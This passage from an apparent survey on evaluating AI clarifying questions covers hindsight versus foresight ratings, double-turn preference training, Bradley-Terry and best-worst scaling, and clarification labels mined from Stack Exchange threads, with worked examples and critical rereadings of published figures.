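*RLHS* (2025), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, calls the result of such a guess "foresight value", the utility a person expects based on their own prediction of what will happen. It warns that the AI's output can distort this prediction, and argues on theoretical grounds that feedback given with hindsight generally leads to better-aligned systems. A clarifying question might distort a rater's prediction by sounding expert, as (c) does.

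Some evidence suggests that people rate too generously without hindsight. *Beyond Turing* (2019) had annotators judge a dialogue system's messages twice, first from the preceding conversation alone and then with the user's next message as well. Without the next message, they overrated the system roughly twice as often as they underrated it. The study covered system messages in general, but the result plausibly applies to clarifying questions, because the user's reply can reveal that they didn't understand the question.

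Seeing the next message doesn't always help. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), annotators rated a dialogue system's responses for relevance and usefulness. Sometimes the user next said they intended to watch something the system hadn't mentioned, which left it unclear whether the response had been useful. Clarifying questions have a similar problem when the answerer volunteers extra information. In the pap smear example, a rater who reads the searcher's full reply may credit the question about a cure with information it didn't ask for.

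### Rating the final response

AI assistants learn partly from preference labels, which annotators usually produce by reading a conversation and ranking several possible next messages. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this practice is why the models of the time seldom asked clarifying questions. Such a question looks incomplete next to a full answer, even if the answer is based on a guess. When the researchers asked who the highest-paid football player was, GPT-4 named soccer players and Gemini named an NFL quarterback, and neither asked which sport they meant.

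They propose "double-turn" preferences instead. An annotator replies to the clarifying question, reads the model's final answer, and prefers whichever question or direct answer led to what they wanted. The researchers then combine the preferences of several annotators.

The experiments used models in place of annotators. The researchers took factual queries from existing collections in which people had already listed the acceptable answers, and treated each distinct answer as the one a different user wanted. For each user, one model read the query, the clarifying question and the wanted answer, then wrote the user's reply. Another model used that reply to answer the query. The question's score was the share of users who got exactly the answer they wanted. The researchers scored a direct answer the same way and preferred it when the scores tied.

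Suppose a soccer fan and an NFL fan ask the same ambiguous question. Asking "Which sport?" scores 1 if both then get the right name, while naming a quarterback straight away scores 0.5 because only the NFL fan gets the right name.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used these scores to train three small models, all now obsolete, to ask better questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on an existing reward model's predictions of which response people would prefer. The reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, so its predictions about a clarifying question didn't take into account what followed. The test set had 1,960 queries. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found.

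| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, trained on judgments of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, trained on judgments of the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging a question by the final answer gave the best result with all three models, 4.4 to 5.6 points above judging the question alone. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight. The reward model was general-purpose, while the double-turn scores came from the same kind of factual query as the test and were based on nearly the same criterion, a match with the expected answer. A fairer test would have people rate the same questions before and after seeing the final answer.

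The gains extended to the 788 test queries with only one accepted answer, where Llama 2 scored 38.3 with double-turn training and 31.0 with the reward model. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is clear. But the simulated user had seen the answer, which may also explain the gains. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it, and a person who really wanted to know the answer could not give that hint.

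They also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from random choices at the same rate. A separate model trained to predict whether clarification was needed reached 59.0%, but following its decisions gave slightly worse final answers (23.9 versus 24.3). The queries that people call ambiguous therefore don't fully match those on which asking helped this model.

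### Lucky questions

Judging questions by their outcomes can reward luck. Suppose Terry runs the combination named in (c). With the invented figures, the post is then worth 0.9 after asking (c) and 0.8 after asking (a). A rater with hindsight would prefer (c), though it would have been the wrong choice for nineteen out of twenty people with the same post.

Averaging over several answerers fixes this. If twenty people had written Terry's post and one of them ran that combination, the average outcome of asking (c) would be 0.4725, which is its expected value. In general, averaging hindsight ratings over a realistic mix of answerers gives expected usefulness without anyone having to guess the probabilities. Averaging foresight ratings over several raters does not, because the raters may all have the same mistaken idea of Terry.

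The remedy works only with enough answerers, in the right proportions. Zhang, Knox and Choi give every distinct answer equal weight, however many people want it. If nine in ten people who ask about football mean soccer, naming the right soccer player satisfies 90% of them but scores only 0.5. Equal weights can even make the score depend on luck again. If each of the two outcomes in Terry's table counts once, (c) rises to 0.675 and (a) falls to 0.6.

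Only about 10% of the queries in the collection they used for preference training had more than one distinct answer, so most of the training labels rested on a single simulated user, with nothing to average. *CLAIM* depends more on luck, since it simulates one answer to each of three candidate questions and keeps the question with the largest drop in entropy, which favors questions that happened to get a helpful reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues come closer to the formula by sampling possible intentions, simulating a reply for each and averaging the results. A real forum thread has only one original asker, such as Terry, so its outcome cannot show whether a question was good or lucky.

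### Who answers and who uses the answer

In the formula, P depends on who answers and U on who uses the answer. *Alexpaca* gives some idea of how much changing either can matter. The researchers deleted one fact from the background to a trivia question, which made the question harder for a language model to answer. One of the authors wrote 400 clarifying questions to recover the missing facts. A second language model, the answerer, responded to each by picking a fact from a list. The researchers then measured how much of the lost score the first model regained.

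These 400 questions recovered 64% of the lost score when the smallest model answered them and 93% when the largest model of the same family did. Recovery also varied with the model that used the answer, from 59% for GPT-4 to 84% for Flan-T5-Base, a much smaller model. *Alexpaca* calls these recovery rates reasonably consistent and concludes that the choice of model has minimal impact on the evaluation.

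The raw scores suggest otherwise. The answers raised Flan-T5-Base's score from 53.0 to 68.8, but GPT-4's only from 63.3 to 68.7, about a third as much. The researchers suspect that the GPT models had memorized large parts of Wikipedia, where the facts came from. An answer missing from the request may still be of little use to someone who already knows it. Similarly, if Parker has seen Terry's error on every version of Ubuntu, the answer to (a) will not help.

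A question's usefulness also depends on how accurate and willing to talk the answerer is. Users in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) were less positive about a system when it relied on their own imperfect answers than when it received perfect ones. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tested an agent that could ask one question per task and reviewed each question before asking it. With GPT-6 Astra, the review raised the task score by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed their original instructions. The researchers say they do not know which kind of user is more realistic. Human raters also have to assume one kind of user, usually without being told that they are making this choice.

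### The answerer's time

None of the usefulness scales described so far lowers a question's rating for the time it takes to answer. Rao and Daumé III's formula has no term for it, and *Alexpaca* covers only questions that place no burden on the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi's scheme uses time only to break ties, so a question that satisfies one more user than a direct answer is rated higher, no matter how many other users have to reply for no benefit.

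The simplest way to account for time is to subtract a penalty from the gain. If the penalty for any reply from Terry is 0.02 on the invented scale, (a) still has a net gain of 0.34, but (b) has a net loss of 0.002. Parker should then not ask (b), even if no other question is available.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have AI agents make this kind of comparison, weighing a question's expected benefit against the mental effort it demands of the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set separate penalties for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving a wrong response. When users can easily correct a wrong response, their system often answers first and lets the user object. Both methods are rules for deciding when an assistant should ask, rather than scales for human raters, who would need to know how much Terry minds being asked.

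*Ask Less, Ask Better* comes closest to such a scale. It gives each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more for the effort of reading and answering it and up to one more if it was not worth asking. The language-model judge sets both added penalties. To score effort, it considers, for example, whether the message asks for one thing or several and whether the user has to decode jargon. The researchers report the total penalty separately from the task score because users differ in how much help they would give up to avoid a question.

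They tested the cost score by having two professional annotators compare pairs of conversations. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions, and the annotators found the one with the higher cost score more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The score for whether questions were worth asking predicted their choices almost as well by itself (73.6%), while the length of the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones. But the annotators only read transcripts of simulated conversations, so they had to imagine the effort of finding an order number or a kernel build, just as other raters have to imagine the answer.

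## Choosing and ranking questions instead of scoring them

Researchers often ask people to choose between clarifying questions or rank them, instead of scoring each one, because comparing questions can be easier. A rater who gives a question 3 out of 4 has to decide what a 3 means. The same rater might not be able to say how useful it would be to know a user's Ubuntu version, but still be sure that it would help more than knowing the make of the wifi card.

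### One best question and any number of valid ones

For their expert study, Rao and Daumé III drew 500 posts at random from three technical forums: 160 from Ask Ubuntu, 90 from a Unix forum and 250 from Super User. For each post, a search program found the ten most similar posts in their collection and took the first question someone had asked about each. The closest match was always the post itself, so one of the ten questions was the one a forum user had actually asked about that post. The other nine came from posts about similar problems, so many of them were sensible too.

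The researchers hired their ten Unix administrators through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and divided them into five pairs. Each pair got 100 posts, so two experts judged every post. Each expert read the post, chose one "best" question from the ten, and marked as "valid" any others that would be okay to ask. The best question also counted as valid.

The two labels suit the product Rao and Daumé III had in mind, which would show Terry a short list of questions while Terry was still writing the post. It matters both that the top question is the best and that the others are reasonable.

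At least one of the two experts chose the original question as the best for 72% of the posts, and both chose it for 20%. On average, an expert picked the original 46% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. Both experts considered the original valid for 76% of the posts, and neither did for 12%. Rao and Daumé III estimate that about 9% of the original questions are not useful, such as "are you seriously asking this question?"

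When scoring a system, the researchers counted a question as "best" if either expert had picked it (the union of their picks). Requiring both picks would have left most posts with no right answer, because the experts seldom agreed on the best question (agreement was 0.15 after correction for chance, against 0.58 for "valid"). The researchers counted a question as "valid" only if both experts had marked it so (the intersection). "Valid" is an easier standard to meet, and the stricter rule keeps one lenient expert from letting a poor question through.

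The scores of a system that picks at random show how easy each rule is to satisfy. A random pick counts as "best" under the union rule 17.5% of the time, so the two experts together chose an average of 1.75 different questions out of the ten for each post. They must therefore have agreed on about 25% of the posts. Since both chose the original question for 20%, they agreed on some other question for only about 5%.

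Both experts consider a randomly picked question valid 26.4% of the time. Rao and Daumé III's system scored 27.7% on "best" and 36.1% on "valid", each about ten points above chance. Its margin was smaller on a short list of five questions, where both experts accepted an average of 1.5 of its questions, compared with 1.3 of five random ones.

The random score also conflicts with another figure in the paper. It implies that the average post has 2.64 questions that both experts accepted. But the paper reports that 85% of posts have "more than 2" such questions and 50% have "more than 3", which would make the average at least 0.85 × 3 + 0.5 = 3.05. The numbers fit only if "more than" means "at least", which lowers the minimum to 0.85 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.2. Most posts still have more than one good question, but the 85% is probably the share with two or more, not three or more. The 60% reported with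 the original question excluded probably needs the same correction.

Picking one question from a list can make experts appear to disagree when they want the same fact, a problem that scoring doesn't have. If the list contains both "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" and "Which release is installed?", two experts may choose different wordings. This could easily happen when the candidates come from similar posts. The "valid" marks reduce the problem because an expert can accept both wordings.

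### Comparing two questions at a time

In a pairwise comparison, annotators choose which of two questions better meets a stated criterion, such as usefulness, and some designs let them answer "no difference". Researchers should randomize which question comes first, since annotators may favor one because of its position.

The main drawback of comparing questions in pairs is the number of comparisons. With n questions there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five questions make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Comparing every pair would have taken each of Rao and Daumé III's experts 4,500 judgments for 100 posts. They instead chose the best question for each post, which settles nine of its 45 pairs at once. If an expert also marks two others as valid, and every valid question outranks every invalid one, that settles another 14. Many pairwise studies avoid the problem by comparing systems instead of long lists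 of candidates, since three systems produce only three pairs for each request.

Researchers can turn the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each question a strength, s, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

so a question with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons out of three.

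Suppose 30 annotators compare each pair of Parker's questions, and (a) beats (b) by 24 to 6, (a) beats (c) by 20 to 10, and (c) beats (b) by 20 to 10. Strengths of 4 for (a), 2 for (c) and 1 for (b) fit these results exactly. For example, (a) should beat (b) with a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which is 24 times out of 30. The other two results would have been enough to predict this even if nobody had compared (a) with (b), so researchers using the model can skip some of the pairs.

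Real results rarely fit this exactly. If (a) had beaten (b) by only 18 to 12, with the other results unchanged, no set of strengths would fit all three results. The usual method finds the strengths that make each question's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, which is 38 for (a), 30 for (c) and 22 for (b). With (b) fixed at 1, the strengths are about 2.1 for (a) and 1.4 for (c).

| Comparison | Actual wins out of 30 | Wins the model expects |
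|---|---|---|
| (a) over (b) | 18 | 20.3 |
| (a) over (c) | 20 | 17.7 |
| (c) over (b) | 20 | 17.7 |

The model assumes all the questions lie on a single scale. If most annotators preferred (a) to (c), (c) to (b) and (b) to (a), all by the same margin, the model would give the three questions equal strengths, and a reader who saw only the strengths would miss the disagreement. The strengths are also relative. Multiplying all of them by ten changes no prediction, so a strength of 4 does not show whether (a) is a good question.

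### Pairwise studies of clarification

*Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) compared answers to clarifying questions, not the questions. The researchers had trained GPT-2, a now-obsolete language model, to play a searcher and answer a search engine's questions. Crowdworkers saw the query, a description of what the searcher wanted, the clarifying question, and two answers, one from the model and one from a person. They picked the more natural answer for 230 pairs and the more useful one for 230 pairs. A useful answer was one that fitted what the searcher wanted and steered the conversation toward it.

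Two workers judged each pair. If they chose the same answer, it won, and if they disagreed, the researchers recorded a tie.

| Criterion | Model's answer won | Person's answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Usefulness | 22% | 27% | 51% |

(The paper's text instead gives 23% and 32% for usefulness, but with 51% ties these would add up to more than 100%.)

The usefulness result is almost exactly what one would expect if both workers had tossed a coin. They would have disagreed half the time, giving 25% wins for each answer and 50% ties. The researchers take the large number of ties as a good sign for their model, but one would expect the same result if the answers were equally useful, if the workers couldn't judge usefulness, or if they didn't try. There is some evidence that they could judge it, because when the GPT-2 model was compared with a weaker one,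 it won 66% of the usefulness comparisons and lost only 3%.

An "equal" option makes ties easier to interpret. Siro and colleagues included one when they asked people to compare a language model's answers with human ones. On usefulness, the model's answers won 38.6% of the comparisons, the human answers won 36.6%, and 24.8% were ties. They counted a pair as a tie when at least two of the three workers called it equal.

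However, annotators may use an "equal" option too freely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, some experts never declared a tie, while others declared ties in up to 25.7% of their comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but these experts may just have been less sure of their judgments.

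Crowdworkers have compared clarifying questions for web search in the same way, with three workers judging each pair. GPT-2 wrote some of the questions from the query alone and others from the query plus keywords for the aspect to ask about. Workers compared both kinds with a fixed template, "Are you interested in" followed by the keywords. They judged the questions written without keywords more useful than the template in 63% of comparisons, and those written with keywords more useful in 60%. When workers compared the two kinds directly, the questions written with keywords won 57% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Zero-shot Clarifying Question Generation for Conversational Search* (2023) notes that this work did not show a clear benefit from the keywords, and argues that the model used them poorly.

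Siro and colleagues had people rank clarifying questions instead of comparing them in pairs, to save time and mental effort. Crowdworkers dragged five questions for the same query into order from most to least helpful, which gave the researchers all ten pairwise comparisons in one task. The questions were shuffled so that each source appeared at the top about a fifth of the time, and three workers ranked each of 200 sets. Questions written by people came last, with an average rank of 4 out of 5. GPT-4, an older model, wrote the highest-ranked questions. The researchers ran it at several levels of randomness to get more varied questions. About 73% of GPT-4's questions offered a choice of answers, while about 81% of the human questions asked for a yes or no. The workers may have liked having the options spelled out, but the study did not test this.

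In *Understanding Modality Preferences in Search Clarification*, Tavakoli, Castiglia and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of designs to study how a search engine should present a clarifying question. They took 100 clarification panes, which are boxes on a results page that contain a clarifying question and clickable answers. An annotator found a picture online for each of the 314 answers, so the researchers could show each pane with text answers, pictures or both. Workers compared two versions of a pane at a time and could say they had no preference. At least three workers judged each pair, and the researchers added more until one option had a majority.

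| Comparison | First version preferred | Second version preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or pictures | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| Text or both | 17% | 79% | 4% |
| Pictures or both | 17% | 71% | 12% |

A Bradley-Terry model fits these results fairly well. Among workers who had a preference, pictures beat text by about 1.4 to 1, and both together beat pictures alone by about 4.2 to 1. From these ratios, the model predicts that both together would win about 85% of comparisons with text alone, and they won about 82%.

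Both versions of a pane asked the same question, so differences between questions can't explain the workers' choices, and the results don't show whether any of the questions was useful. When asked for their reasons after comparing text with both together, 68% said that having both would help them make better decisions and 62% said it would help them decide faster. But Tavakoli and colleagues didn't measure the workers' decisions, and they acknowledge that the workers weren't really searching for anything.

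### Is ranking more reliable than rating?

Raters tend to use the same scale differently, and a single rater may use it differently from day to day. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared rating scales with best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best of four items and D the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown, so two choices settle five of the six pairs. An item's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

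Best-worst scaling usually needs 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item. Ten clarifying questions would need 15 to 20 sets, while comparing every pair would take 45 comparisons.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. In the rating condition, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best-worst condition, ten workers judged each of about 6,400 sets of four terms, so both conditions had the same total number of annotations. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split each method's annotations in half, ranked the terms from each half and correlated the two rankings.

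With all the annotations, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer annotations. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term, while ratings needed ten. The difference was greatest for positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Individual raters were also inconsistent. When they rated the same term again a few minutes to a few days later, they gave it a different score 37% of the time.

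The comparison somewhat favors best-worst scaling, because each of its annotations involves two choices among four items. Even with each choice counted separately, it uses fewer judgments, with six choices per term against ten ratings. But workers had to read twelve terms to make those six choices, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not try to measure the effort. Reading a few extra words takes almost no time. A clarifying question takes longer to judge, though annotators can read Terry's post once and then judge four questions about it.

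Later tests favor relative methods, though not in every case. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) used the same kind of split-half test on two collections of news summaries. Best-worst scaling scored 87.7 out of 100 on one collection, compared with 45.6 for ratings, but ratings scored slightly higher on the other, 92.8 to 90.3. It may be hard to tell in advance whether ratings will work as well as best-worst scaling on a given set of material.

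In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the correlation between an individual expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairwise comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another, but an expert who gives mostly extreme scores can still rank the items in the same order as everyone else. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 study in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they rated texts than when they ranked them.

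None of these tests used clarifying questions, but annotators probably use scales inconsistently when rating those too, since Zhang and Zhu's annotators gave much lower specificity scores than Rao and Daumé's on a nearly identical scale. It's less clear that ranking would help when annotators disagree about what Terry knows or what Parker needs, because two annotators who imagine different answers will rank the questions differently, just as they would score them differently. A reliable ranking can also be wrong. Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured only whether their results were repeatable because, as they point out, nobody knows the true positivity of a word.

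Clarifying questions also differ from words because each belongs to a particular request. While annotators can judge whether "good" is more positive than "okay", it makes little sense to ask them whether a question about Terry's Ubuntu version is better than one about a duvet cover. They can rank only questions about the same request, so their rankings don't show for which requests a system asks useful questions.

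Some designs combine ranking with rating. In MIMICS-Duo, workers give star ratings to clarification panes shown side by side. *Baby Bear* (2024) describes a version of best-worst scaling in which annotators also rate, on a three-point scale, how far apart the best and worst items are. This distinguishes small differences from large ones, but the best item could still be poor.

### When the best question is not worth asking

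Suppose someone looking for courses tells a search engine, "Tell me about computer programming". *Zero-shot Clarifying Question Generation for Conversational Search* gives two examples of useless questions the search engine might ask. One asks whether the person is interested in computer programming, which repeats the query. The other asks whether they want programming courses for children, which is too specific. A pairwise comparison of these questions would produce a winner or a tie, and neither result would show that both are useless. The paper's annotators graded each question's usefulness as good, fair or bad, so they could grade both as bad.

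Rao and Daumé III's experts couldn't reject all ten questions either. They had to choose a best one, which automatically counted as valid. This may not have mattered much for the posts in the study, because a forum user had asked a question about each one and its author had replied or edited the post. But the system Rao and Daumé III had in mind would also suggest questions about posts that already contain everything a helper needs, and the experts' labels can't show how often suggesting a question would be a mistake.

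A ranking leaves the same doubt, because an average rank of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the human questions in Siro and colleagues' study were bad or just not as good as the others. The researchers also had language models score the questions for usefulness from 1 to 10. The human questions averaged 4.2 and the top-ranked questions 8.4, which suggests a large gap. But these scores came from models, and the people who ranked the questions never said whether they would have wanted to answer any of them.

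One solution is to let annotators choose "ask nothing". This can be an extra item when they pick from a list. In pairwise comparisons, it can be treated as another question, which raises the number of pairs for ten questions from 45 to 55. Its Bradley-Terry strength then gives a reference point for the other strengths. If "ask nothing" had a strength of 2 in the first example, (a) would be worth asking because its strength is 4, (b) would not because its strength is 1, and (c) would be a toss-up.

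Neither Rao and Daumé III nor Siro and colleagues let people say that they would prefer no question. Tavakoli and colleagues let workers say that they had no preference between two panes, but not that they would rather see neither. Zhang, Knox and Choi's double-turn preferences come closer to offering this option, because a clarifying question is judged against a direct answer.

Annotators can't judge the option "ask nothing" without knowing what would happen next. If Parker would suggest a fix that works on most versions of Ubuntu, even a fairly good question may not be worth Terry's time, but if Parker would give up and move on to another post, almost any relevant question is better than asking nothing. An AI assistant would normally answer straight away, so annotators should see that answer next to the clarifying question.

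## Labels taken from community question-answering sites

Forum users ask one another clarifying questions every day, and the sites keep a public record of what happened next. Researchers can turn this record into labels without hiring annotators. They treat a question in the comments as a good one because somebody chose to ask it, and as a better one if the poster replied or added the missing detail to the post. (The poster is the answerer here, and the helper who comments is the asker.)

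Most of this work uses Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Ask Ubuntu and the programming site Stack Overflow. Helpers ask their questions in comments under the post, and the site saves every version of the post, with the time and author of each edit. But users can only upvote comments, not downvote them, as *RAG-Reflect* (2026) explains. Nothing in the record marks a clarifying question as bad, so researchers who need examples of bad questions have to infer them.

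### From a thread to a labeled example

Rao and Daumé III trained their system on triples of a post as first written, a clarifying question and its answer. They used edit histories to find posts that their authors had updated, and recovered the original version of each. They then took the first comment that contained a question and cut it off at the question mark.

The answer could come from the poster's next comment or from an edit to the post. Edits had to be longer than four words, to exclude corrections of grammar and style. If the poster had made several edits, the researchers took the first one after the question. If there was both a comment and an edit, they kept whichever was closer in meaning to the question, according to an automatic measure. This gave them 77,097 triples of post, question and answer, half from Super User and the rest from Ask Ubuntu and a Unix forum.

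Each of these rules can fail. If Terry answered question (a) by adding only "Ubuntu 14.04 LTS" to the post, the edit would be too short to count, and the program might match the question with a later, longer edit about something else. Cutting the comment at the question mark removes anything the helper wrote afterwards, such as the reason for asking. Trienes and Balog (2019) used a similar rule in *Identifying Unclear Questions in Community Question Answering Websites* to find posts that needed clarification. They admit that it misses requests like "Please post your code" and keeps rhetorical questions like "Is this a real question?"

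Choosing the nearest edit makes sense when posters react quickly. *The Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* (2018) describes a poster who promised more detail in a comment and added it nine minutes later. But 35% to 40% of the posts in Rao and Daumé III's data received more than one clarifying question. If two helpers ask different things within a few minutes, the next edit may answer the second question but be paired with the first in the triple.

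Some of the questions are also poor. The handwritten rules may not have caught all of the 7% that were suggestions. The researchers consider 9% not useful, including "do you mind making that an answer?", which looks like a message to another helper.

In the training labels, the nine questions borrowed from similar posts also count as wrong, though Rao and Daumé III acknowledge that some of them would be good to ask. In their expert study, the original question accounts for 0.76 of the 2.64 candidates per post that both experts accepted on average, and the other nine account for 1.88. Both experts therefore approved of about 21% of the questions that this scheme labels wrong. The study used test posts, but the researchers built the training data in the same way.

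### Two million examples from a classifier

In *ClarQ*, Kumar and Black (2020) object that simple rules let in too much noise and that three similar computing forums give too narrow a range of questions. They trained a classifier to decide whether a comment is a clarifying question and ran it on 6.2 million post-comment pairs from 173 Stack Exchange sites.

The classifier's labeled examples also came from a rule. Kumar and Black treated the last comment on each post as a clarifying question if it had a question mark. They chose the last comment, rather than the first as Rao and Daumé III had, because they thought it was more likely to sum up what the post needed. As a counterexample, they paired the post with a random question from the same site. This gave 1.8 million pairs, half of each kind.

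They trained the classifier on these pairs, kept the 40% of its correct positives with the highest confidence, and retrained it on those, for five rounds. They then worked back through the larger sets, readmitting examples that the classifier accepted. In the end, it accepted 2,079,300 of the 6.2 million pairs.

In a test on 700 hand-labeled comments, 82% of the comments the classifier accepted were clarifying questions, and it found 41% of all the clarifying questions. Because 70% of the test comments were clarifying questions, a program that accepted every comment would have been right 70% of the time, which makes the 82% less impressive. If the 82% holds for the whole dataset, about 370,000 of its two million examples are not clarifying questions.

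From these counterexamples, the classifier also learns only to distinguish a question that fits the post from one written for another post, and a suggestion fits its post as well as a real question does. Kumar and Black's own check has the same weakness. They had a program pick the right answer to a post from 100 candidates, and adding the clarifying question to the post raised its success rate from 75.1% to 79.1%. "Have you considered installing X?" would make the right answer much easier to pick if that answer was to install X.

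### Useful and non-useful questions on three forums

Tavakoli, Zamani and colleagues (2022) made a more detailed attempt to label usefulness in *Analyzing clarification in asynchronous information-seeking conversations*. They studied ten years of posts on three Stack Exchange forums, covering quantitative finance, English usage, and science fiction and fantasy. They collected comments that contained a question and came from someone other than the poster, whom they call the "Asker". A later comment counted as a reply if it began with "@" and the username of the person who asked the question, and that person had not commented again in between.

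By this count, posters replied to 6% to 9% of the questions, and nobody replied to 85% to 90%. The true share without a response is probably lower, because the rule misses replies that leave out the username and edits that add the missing detail. If Terry adds the version number to the post without replying, that edit can produce a positive example under Rao and Daumé III's rules, but the question counts as unanswered under Tavakoli and colleagues' rules.

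They started with a definition that a program can apply to a whole forum. A question counts as useful if the poster answered it and the post has an accepted answer, meaning one the poster marked as the solution. It counts as non-useful if nobody answered it but the post still got an accepted answer. Question (a) would therefore count as non-useful if Terry answered it by editing the post instead of replying, and then accepted Parker's fix.

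Tavakoli and colleagues then had three annotators, one of whom knew finance, label a sample of 557 comments over three months. The annotators answered four questions about them:

- Is the comment really a clarifying question? It has to be clear and on topic, and must not be sarcastic, rhetorical or a suggestion.
- Is the reply informative? It has to respond to at least part of the question.
- Is the question valuable for the post? It has to try to resolve an ambiguity or fill a gap.
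- Is the question valuable for the accepted answer? The reply has to have improved that answer or been necessary for it.

The annotators initially agreed on 363 of the 557. They discussed the other 194, refined the guidelines and labeled those 194 again. They settled the 17 still in dispute by majority vote.

The labels allowed a stricter definition. A question is useful only if the poster gave an informative answer and the question was valuable for both the post and the accepted answer. It is non-useful if nobody answered it, it had no value for the post, and the post still got an accepted answer. This corrects the worst mistake in the example, since annotators would see that question (a) fills a gap in Terry's post. But question (a) got no reply, so it can't count as useful and gets neither label. A good question on a post with no accepted answer also gets neither label.

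### Types of clarifying question

Tavakoli and colleagues also wanted to know which kinds of questions are useful. In the closest earlier work, Braslavski and colleagues (2017) sorted question comments on two Stack Exchange sites into six types, plus a seventh for comments that were not clarifying questions. They used less than half as many comments as Tavakoli and colleagues and did not consider whether anyone had replied. The table shows how the types in the newer study relate to theirs.

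| Type | Example | Nearest types in Braslavski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity or incompleteness | "How much money did you assume to start with?" | More info, part of Reason |
| Confirmation | "Does it have to be a single word?" | Check, Selection |
| General | "Would you like to make the question more specific?" | General, part of Reason |
| Incorrectness | "Are you sure it is 62 and not 66?" | None |
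| Paraphrasing | "Are you asking how to write an exchange simulator?" | None |
| Suggestion | "Have you considered using the Fama/French market factor as a reference?" | Experience |

The last example could also be a confirmation, and the researchers gave it both labels. The analysis of types covered all the question comments, whether or not they were clarifying questions, so it includes suggestions even though the annotators were told not to count them as clarifying questions.

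Two annotators labeled the types of 376 comments from the finance forum, all of them questions that the poster had answered. A classifier trained on most of these comments then labeled the rest of the data. It was right about 78% of the time on the comments held back for testing, and about 72% of the time when annotators checked a tenth of its output.

The type of a clarifying question does little to predict whether it will be useful. Ambiguity or incompleteness was the most common type among useful questions, followed by confirmation, but these were also the most common types overall. Posters answered all six types at fairly similar rates, and once they had answered, the type made little difference to whether the post ended with an accepted answer.

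The wording of useful and non-useful questions differed more. "Do you mean" was more typical of useful questions, while "What is" and "What are" were more typical of non-useful ones. This may be because a poster can answer "Do you mean X?" with a single word. If so, the pattern reflects how easy a question is to answer more than whether it is worth asking.

### Does a reply mean that the question was useful?

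The annotators' labels can be used to check the assumption that questions which got replies were good. The table shows what share of the sampled comments were actually clarifying questions.

| Forum | Poster replied | Nobody replied |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative finance | 79% | 69% |
| English usage | 55% | 43% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 64% | 60% |

Depending on the forum, between a fifth and almost half of the comments that posters answered were not clarifying questions. On all three forums, clarifying questions made up a larger share of answered comments than of unanswered ones, but each figure comes from fewer than 70 comments, and none of the three differences is statistically reliable by itself.

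The lack of a reply is even weaker evidence that a question was bad. The English forum had about 57,000 unanswered comments. If 43% of them were real clarifying questions, about 24,000 such questions went unanswered, while posters answered about 2,200. A researcher who treated the lack of a reply as a negative label would then reject about ten clear, on-topic questions for every one that a reply confirmed.

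More than 90% of the real clarifying questions with a reply got an informative one, but "informative" only means that the reply addressed the question. If Parker asks about the wifi card and Terry names the make, the reply is informative even if it doesn't help. The label "valuable for the post" is better evidence, because annotators could give it whether or not anyone had replied. Tavakoli and colleagues found that questions answered by the poster got this label more often than unanswered ones. The label "valuable for the accepted answer" can't be used to test the assumption, because the guidelines allowed annotators to give it only to questions with an informative reply.

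An edit can be a real response to a comment and still be useless for a researcher's purpose. In *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes* (2020), people reviewed 1,482 pairs in which a comment had led to an edit, and they judged only 27% useful. The researchers wanted changes they could recommend to other programmers, and many edits made sense only in their own thread. The 27% therefore doesn't measure how often a comment helped the thread it was in.

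Posters also ignore good questions, perhaps because they have left the site or solved the problem themselves. They may also not reply because they don't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a question about the internal state of a cache manager, which could be important but a typical user can't answer. In that case, silence does point to a fault in the question, because the poster can't answer it, but the helper may have been right about what information was missing.

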